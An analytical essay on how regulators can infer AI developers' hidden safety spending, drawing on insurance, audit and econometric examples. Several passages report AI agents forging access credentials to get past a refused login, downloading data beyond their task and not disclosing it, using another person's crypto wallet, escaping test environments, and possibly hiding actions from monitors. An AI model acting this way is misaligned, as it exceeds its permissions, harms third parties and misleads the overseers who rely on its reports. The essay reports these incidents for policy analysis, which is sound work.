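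The most an insurer can lose limits how much it will spend on monitoring. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and its insurer, whose liability is also limited, has $1 billion to pay claims. A monitoring programme that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $25 million a year on average, but it would save the insurer only $0.5 million, so the insurer would not pay for it.

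Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, recommends an insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks. Ideally, a few large developers would share and jointly own one specialised insurer. It would have no competitors to undercut, and each developer would have some reason to worry about the others' carelessness. Trout would bar developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own alone.

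Premiums could give regulators some evidence about risk. If an insurer charges $2 million a year to cover a possible $1 billion loss and expects at least to break even, it must think the annual chance of that loss is no more than 0.2%. But this opinion is weak evidence if the insurer hasn't inspected the company.

### Using a few audits to learn about other firms

A regulator that can't audit every firm every year can use a few audits to calibrate a model of the rest. In the earlier example of a hypothetical plant, fines of $50 million and $100 million led to risks of 3% and 2%, but these responses did not reveal what the firm spent on safety. Suppose an auditor finds that it spent $3.6 million a year under the lower fine and $4.8 million under the higher one. The model's formula gives

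extra spending = A × ln(3% / 2%)

The extra $1.2 million implies that A, the cost of safety, is about 3. This rules out the optimistic firm in the same example, whose A was 1.5. The total spending then reveals the risk the plant would pose with no safety spending:

p₀ = 2% × exp(4.8 / 3) ≈ 10%

The regulator can now calculate the firm's spending in other years from its risk alone, if she can measure that risk and neither A nor p₀ has changed. She uses data from the two audited years instead of assumptions about the firm's beliefs and its starting risk.

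A regulator can also use random inspections of some firms to learn which others to inspect. The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, assigned some of its inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* uses these to estimate that an inspection reduced serious injuries and illnesses by 9% over the next five years, and to predict which workplaces would benefit most. In simulations, inspecting those workplaces would have prevented 66% more injuries at the inspected sites without raising costs. As in Gujarat, the random inspections themselves prevent less harm than well-targeted ones.

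The calibration fails if the audited firms differ from the rest in ways the regulator can't see. Suppose 50 firms each spend $8 million a year on safety and another 50 each spend $2 million. If 80% of the high spenders and 20% of the low spenders volunteer for an audit, the volunteers spend an average of $6.8 million and the other firms an average of $3.2 million. A regulator who assumed that the other firms resembled the volunteers would estimate their spending at more than twice its true level. A regulator who audited only the firms she suspected would tend to underestimate the spending of the rest.

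About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat audit experiment filed no report in a given year, although the law required one. The estimated fall in pollution was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, among plants that did file. Duflo and colleagues think this is because especially dirty plants under the old audit system avoided filing. For their main estimate, they measured pollution at plants whether or not they had filed. Their conclusions about auditors' honesty held when they gave more weight to plants that had filed but resembled those that hadn't in size, industry and other recorded features. This weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences between the two groups.

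Auditing a firm can also make it unrepresentative of other firms. Plants with honest auditors cut their pollution, so a regulator who used them to estimate pollution elsewhere would get too low a figure. When the researchers checked the old system, they avoided this problem by sending the colleges unannounced and keeping the results from the board. However, they favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the 29% figure for false readings may not apply to auditors who worked only under the old ones.

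There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a regulator who audited three at random would learn little about the others. She could instead require access to all of them and examine a random selection of weeks or training runs at each. The selection would have to be unannounced, because a developer that knew which week an auditor would examine could move staff and computing power to safety work for that week. Gujarat's auditors booked their visits in advance, which gave factories a chance to run their pollution-control equipment on the day.

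## Which assumptions fail for AI developers

The researchers in the earlier cases inferred different hidden quantities and relied on different assumptions to do it.

| Case | Hidden quantity | What researchers observed | Policy variation | Assumed objective | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bus operators | Managers' effort to cut costs | Operating costs | Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts in different cities | Profit, minus the burden of effort | Each operator's effort and type, given assumed formulas |
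| American power companies | Effort to cut costs | Fuel use and operating costs | Periods during and between price reviews | Profit, minus the burden of effort | Savings between reviews |
| American carmakers | Marginal cost of saving fuel | Use of the ethanol credit | None needed, because the credit had a known cost | Cheapest compliance | $9 to $27 per vehicle for 1 mpg |
| California wastewater plants | Cost of preventing violations | Self-reported violations and fines | A near-doubling of the expected fine | Lowest total of compliance costs and fines | Plants' relative costs, and about $1,400 to prevent one more violation at the median plant |
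| American nuclear plants | Care in operation | Fires, radiation exposure and unplanned power changes | Sale of about half the reactors | Profit from running time | A possible improvement in safety, which other researchers dispute |
| Oil tankers and barges | Care in handling oil | Sizes of recorded spills | Hours of Coast Guard patrols and monitoring | Lowest expected cost | Effect of enforcement on spill size |
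| German banks | True risk of loans | Reported risk and later defaults | Gradual move of loans to new rules | A lower capital requirement | Size of the understatement |
| Gujarat factories | Honesty of auditors | Auditors' readings and repeat readings | A lottery | None needed to compare readings | Share of false readings |

None of these studies recovered a firm's total safety investment, but the studies of buses, power companies and wastewater plants could still estimate hidden costs or effort. They could do this because the firms plausibly wanted to save money and knew roughly how their choices affected their costs, and because they did much the same work every year. The researchers also had hundreds or thousands of records of costs or violations, and some idea why the rules differed between firms or years.

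AI developers lack most of these advantages.

### What AI developers want

Profit is a reasonable first guess about what a developer wants, but OpenAI and Anthropic also have official missions. *An Open Letter*, part of Not For Private Gain's campaign for non-profit control of OpenAI, says that the company's articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not serving anyone's private gain. OpenAI says that its non-profit oversees and controls its for-profit business. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, its value reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

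In the earlier model of a hypothetical plant, a sincere mission affects the firm's responses to fines in the same way as a private loss. Those responses showed that the firm acted as if an accident would cost it $50 million besides the fine. Lost customers might account for $20 million of that, and managers' concern for the public for the other $30 million. A regulator can predict the response to a larger fine without knowing the split. But if investors took control and ignored harm to the public, the firm's chosen risk at a fine of $100 million would rise from 2% to 2.5%, and the regulator couldn't have predicted that increase from the firm's past responses.

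Both companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026, which may seem to contradict a profit model. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, because the successor did worse in safety tests.

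In November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a long time when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. Delaying training and moving staff to safety work are both forms of safety investment, so if these accounts are accurate, Anthropic's safety investment rose.

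It is hard to cite Anthropic's delay as a clear sacrifice of shareholders' money. If the delay cost $3 billion, lowering the chance of a ruinous accident by a quarter of a percentage point would cover that cost for a company worth $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, a gain of about $90 billion. Investors may have thought that the delay made the company safer, or that it was a sign of an especially powerful model. Rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, though some experts dismissed them. One morning's price change isn't enough to separate these explanations, and Amodei could not have been sure the shares would rise when he made the decision.

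Profit-seeking explains OpenAI's decisions at least as well. Its pauses followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI gave up revenue by withholding a finished model, but a model that does badly in safety tests may also be a worse product. The delay was also brief. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

Safety can also help a company attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Replying in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies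 to overestimate its importance. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks it sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

In February Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to consider pausing development, but in November it slowed down alone. The withdrawal fits a profit model, because a company in a close race gains by keeping its options open. It also fits a company that intended to be careful but did not want to be bound by a rule written years earlier, and the November delay makes that explanation more plausible. An analyst who used the withdrawal to estimate how much delay Anthropic would accept would have guessed too low. The company now plans a new policy on the pace of development, due in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,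 2027*, 2026).

Because developers are racing one another, each one's choices also depend on what it expects of its rivals. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they could monitor their models better. If Anthropic's managers had come to expect more restraint from OpenAI, they would have seen less disadvantage in a delay, even if their goals had not changed.

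A profit model can fit all these events if the analyst can choose how much the developer expects to lose from an accident, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. Precautions that a developer keeps secret would be a better test. They can't win over customers, recruits or investors, so a developer that takes many of them must either fear accidents or care about something besides money.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

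A developer that tests a model for two weeks before release, when outside experts recommend ten, may care mainly about revenue and have judged the danger correctly, or it may care a great deal about safety and have badly underestimated the danger. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine which explanation is right. They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want, but the problem arises for any agent that may be irrational.

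Armstrong and Mindermann explain an agent's behaviour by combining a reward function with a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how well it serves the agent's goals. The planner, which includes all the agent's biases and errors, turns those goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour, because for each one some planner turns it into exactly those actions.

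Some of the explanations that fit a developer's behavior are absurd. The developer might have no goals and follow a fixed routine. Its only goal might be to do exactly what it does. Or its only goal might be to avoid that behavior, and it fails every time.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner, and they argue that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. A sensible explanation has to describe the agent's particular biases, which takes a longer program, while the absurd ones need little more than a description of what the agent does. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the worst outcomes and is bad at achieving them, also adds very little to the program.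 The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that computer scientists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

An observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation can't supply. Economists do this when they assume that a bus operator wants profit and is competent at pursuing it. Few people would object to that, but the same assumption is harder to defend for a company that has a public mission and is building something nobody fully understands.

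The result matters because regulators have to predict how developers will respond to untried rules, and the competing explanations give different predictions. If the developer in the example underestimated the danger, better evidence might persuade it to test for ten weeks, but if it cared mainly about revenue, the regulator would need a fine or a legal requirement. An internal memo that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would suggest that the developer underestimated the danger, but only if the regulator assumed that the memo's author was honest.

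### What developers know about their own systems

Developers may well underestimate danger, because in 2026 OpenAI repeatedly learned late what its own systems had done. On 17 June, a model in training was refused access to a government website where it was looking for hospital-bed statistics. The model obtained the secret key that the site used to authorise visitors and used it to make its own passes. It downloaded 24 years of data, although its task called for only one year, and did not mention this in its answer. OpenAI discovered this on 13 August, when it reran its monitoring system on old training records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026).

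On 26 June another model used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to pay fees in a test currency with no market value. OpenAI identified this 91 days later, on 25 September, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*.

By mid-October, OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, but the company identified or published them months later (Financiarul, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, 2026). The model that graded the hospital task accepted some answers and did not consistently flag the break-in, so training may have rewarded the break-in. Outsiders also found attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, including some on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026).

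A firm that does not know its own risk can't reveal it through its response to regulation. Like the optimistic firm in the earlier model, it responds to the risk it believes it has, so it may become safer after learning its actual risk even if the fine stays the same.

Anyone studying European regulation faces this problem in practice, because OpenAI discovered the hospital incident 11 days after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers. If OpenAI's security improved that autumn, the cause could be the threat of fines, the discovery, or both. Comparing the company before and after August would not separate the two effects.

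Developers' knowledge may be improving. OpenAI says its monitoring system now covers all traffic, and the company has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). This should give OpenAI a better idea of how often its models break into websites, but it won't directly show how likely a catastrophe is, since there have been no catastrophes to compare with the company's estimates.

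### Few firms, changing technology and rules that developers help to write

Blundell and colleagues had records of about 108,000 industrial plants, while the AI Safety Index graded nine developers. Suppose a regulator picked two of four leading developers at random for a stricter rule, and both then improved more than either of the other two. If the rule had no effect, chance would produce this result one time in six. Observing each developer for longer would help only if its technology stayed much the same.

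The assumption that safety costs stay stable fails for AI developers. Kang and Silveira could reasonably assume that a wastewater plant's costs were similar before and after the change in fines, but OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, withheld its successor and released Astra 6.2 within about three months. A new model may be harder to control than the last, which would make each reduction in risk more expensive.

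Even a modest change of this kind can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the fine in the earlier model rises from $50 million to $100 million while the firm's cost of safety, A, rises from 3 to 4. The firm's risk falls only from 3% to 2.67%. An analyst who assumes that only the fine has changed will fit one pair of values to both risks and conclude that A is 12 and that an accident would cost the firm $350 million besides the fine. The true private loss is $50 million, so she has overestimated it sevenfold and the cost of safety at least threefold.

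Penalties also provide little variation so far. By October 2026 the Commission was still reviewing developers' replies to its first questions. Until it issues a fine, developers can only guess how likely and how large fines will be, and an analyst has to make assumptions about those guesses.

Developers also influence the rules they will face. Amodei's essay outlines a law with five elements, including independent testing and a limit on using AI to build more capable AI, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it. He proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. If Congress later required 14 days, Anthropic would already comply. An analyst who compared its behavior before and after the law would find no change and might conclude that waiting was no burden, even though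 Anthropic had taken on that burden before the law required it.

A developer may also propose the measure a rule will use. Pachocki suggests tracking capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that developers test on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki's essay therefore recommends combining several measures, and a rule that used perplexity alone would encourage developers to game it.

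Finally, some safety work improves the product. Anthropic's reassigned staff went mainly to alignment and security, and alignment includes getting a model to follow users' instructions, which customers pay for. Suppose half of what a developer spends on safety comes back as extra revenue. Each dollar then costs it only 50 cents, and its response to fines reflects that net cost. An analyst who ignored the revenue would mistake the net cost for total spending and underestimate spending by half. A regulator could also overestimate safety spending by counting everyone with "alignment" in their job title, which would include people who mainly make the product more useful.

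### What incidents and security tests can still reveal

Inference is still possible despite these problems, because smaller incidents can serve as precursors of serious ones, as they do at nuclear plants. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models did unexpected or forbidden things during testing, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. If the frequency of such incidents rises and falls in proportion to serious risk, a regulator can learn from them without knowing how large that risk is.

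Suppose a developer has 300 incidents a year when the fine for an accident is $50 million and 200 when it is $100 million. In the earlier model, this drop of a third implies a private loss of $50 million, whether the chance of a serious accident is 2% or 0.002%. The regulator can then predict that a fine of $150 million would reduce incidents to 150. If serious risk is proportional to incidents, it would also be half its level under the $50 million fine.

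Published incident counts aren't yet good enough to infer a developer's safety investment. OpenAI says its disclosures do not indicate how often its models misbehave, and a company that searches harder will find more incidents. But a developer can search its old records with new tools, whereas a nuclear regulator can't go back and inspect a plant as it was last year. Suppose a developer's old monitor found 4 incidents in a million training runs in June, and a better one finds 6 in a million runs in October. Incidents seem to have risen by half, but if the better monitor finds 12 in the June records, they have actually fallen by half.

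This comparison assumes that newer models are no better at evading the monitor. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The victims of incidents provide evidence that developers don't control. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, examined its own systems and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits and tried to break into a note-taking tool. The agents' millions of automated requests may also have contributed to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). The public never saw the edits, so the harm was minor.

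A regulator can use two independent lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents and outsiders find 10, of which 8 are also on the developer's list. If outsiders are equally likely to find any incident, the developer's list includes about 80% of all incidents, so the total is about 50. If the incidents the developer tends to miss are also harder for outsiders to find, the true total is higher.

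Security practice is easier to measure than catastrophic risk because testers can attack a system and see whether the attack works. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Repeating the tests would show how many attacks still worked, and doing so on a fixed schedule would also show how quickly the company fixed weaknesses.

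A target that a developer sets in advance can also be informative. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by January 2027, an internal method that could get past its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons at least as well as its outside testers could. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with paid outside attempts on its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, though an outside evaluator could repeat the comparison. It also had a reason to choose a target it could reach, as factories did under the ratchet effect.

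### How wide the range of spending becomes

Where no assumption justifies a single figure, a regulator can still calculate a range. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) describes starting with the data alone, adding assumptions one at a time, and reporting how much each one narrows the range. She quotes the economists Koopmans and Reiersøl, who warned in 1950 against choosing a model because it gives a definite answer.

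In the earlier numerical model, the firm's risk was 3% at a fine of $50 million and 2% at a fine of $100 million. From these responses, we can infer only that A/b = 3, where A is the cost of safety and b is the firm's believed risk divided by its true risk. If the firm's belief may be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, b is between 0.2 and 5, so A is between 0.6 and 15. The table shows the resulting ranges for safety spending, in millions of dollars a year.

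| Assumption about the firm | Extra spending at the higher fine | Total spending at the higher fine |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its risk correctly | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Its belief is within a factor of two of the truth | 0.6 to 2.4 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Its belief is within a factor of five | 0.2 to 6.1 | 1.0 to 24.1 |
| Its belief is within a factor of five, and up to half its safety spending comes back as revenue | 0.2 to 12.2 | 1.0 to 48.3 |
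| Its belief is within a factor of five, but it never overestimates its risk | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 4.8 |

If the estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, the highest estimate is 25 times the lowest. All these figures depend on the same formula for how spending reduces risk, and on a 10% risk with no safety spending. If that risk could be as high as 20%, the upper limit on total spending in the third row rises from $24.1 million to $34.5 million.

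Even a range this wide can be useful to the regulator. Every row of the table implies that the firm spends at least $500,000 a year. The third row doesn't settle whether it spends $10 million, but the last row implies that it doesn't. To rely on the last row, she would have to defend the assumption that the firm doesn't overestimate its risk. OpenAI's late discoveries support that assumption for break-ins by its models, but less strongly for catastrophes, because a developer could underestimate everyday incidents and still overestimate the chance of a disaster.

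The regulator can narrow the range most by finding out how likely the firm thinks an accident is. In the model, A equals that believed risk multiplied by the firm's total loss in an accident. Suppose the firm's incidents fall by a third when the fine rises from $50 million to $100 million, which implies a total loss of $150 million at the higher fine. If its internal documents put the risk of an accident at 1%, A is 1.5 and the extra spending is about $0.6 million, whatever the true risk. But the documents are reliable only if the people who wrote them did not expect a regulator to use them. A developer that expected its risk estimates to determine its obligations would have the same reason to lower them as the German banks did.
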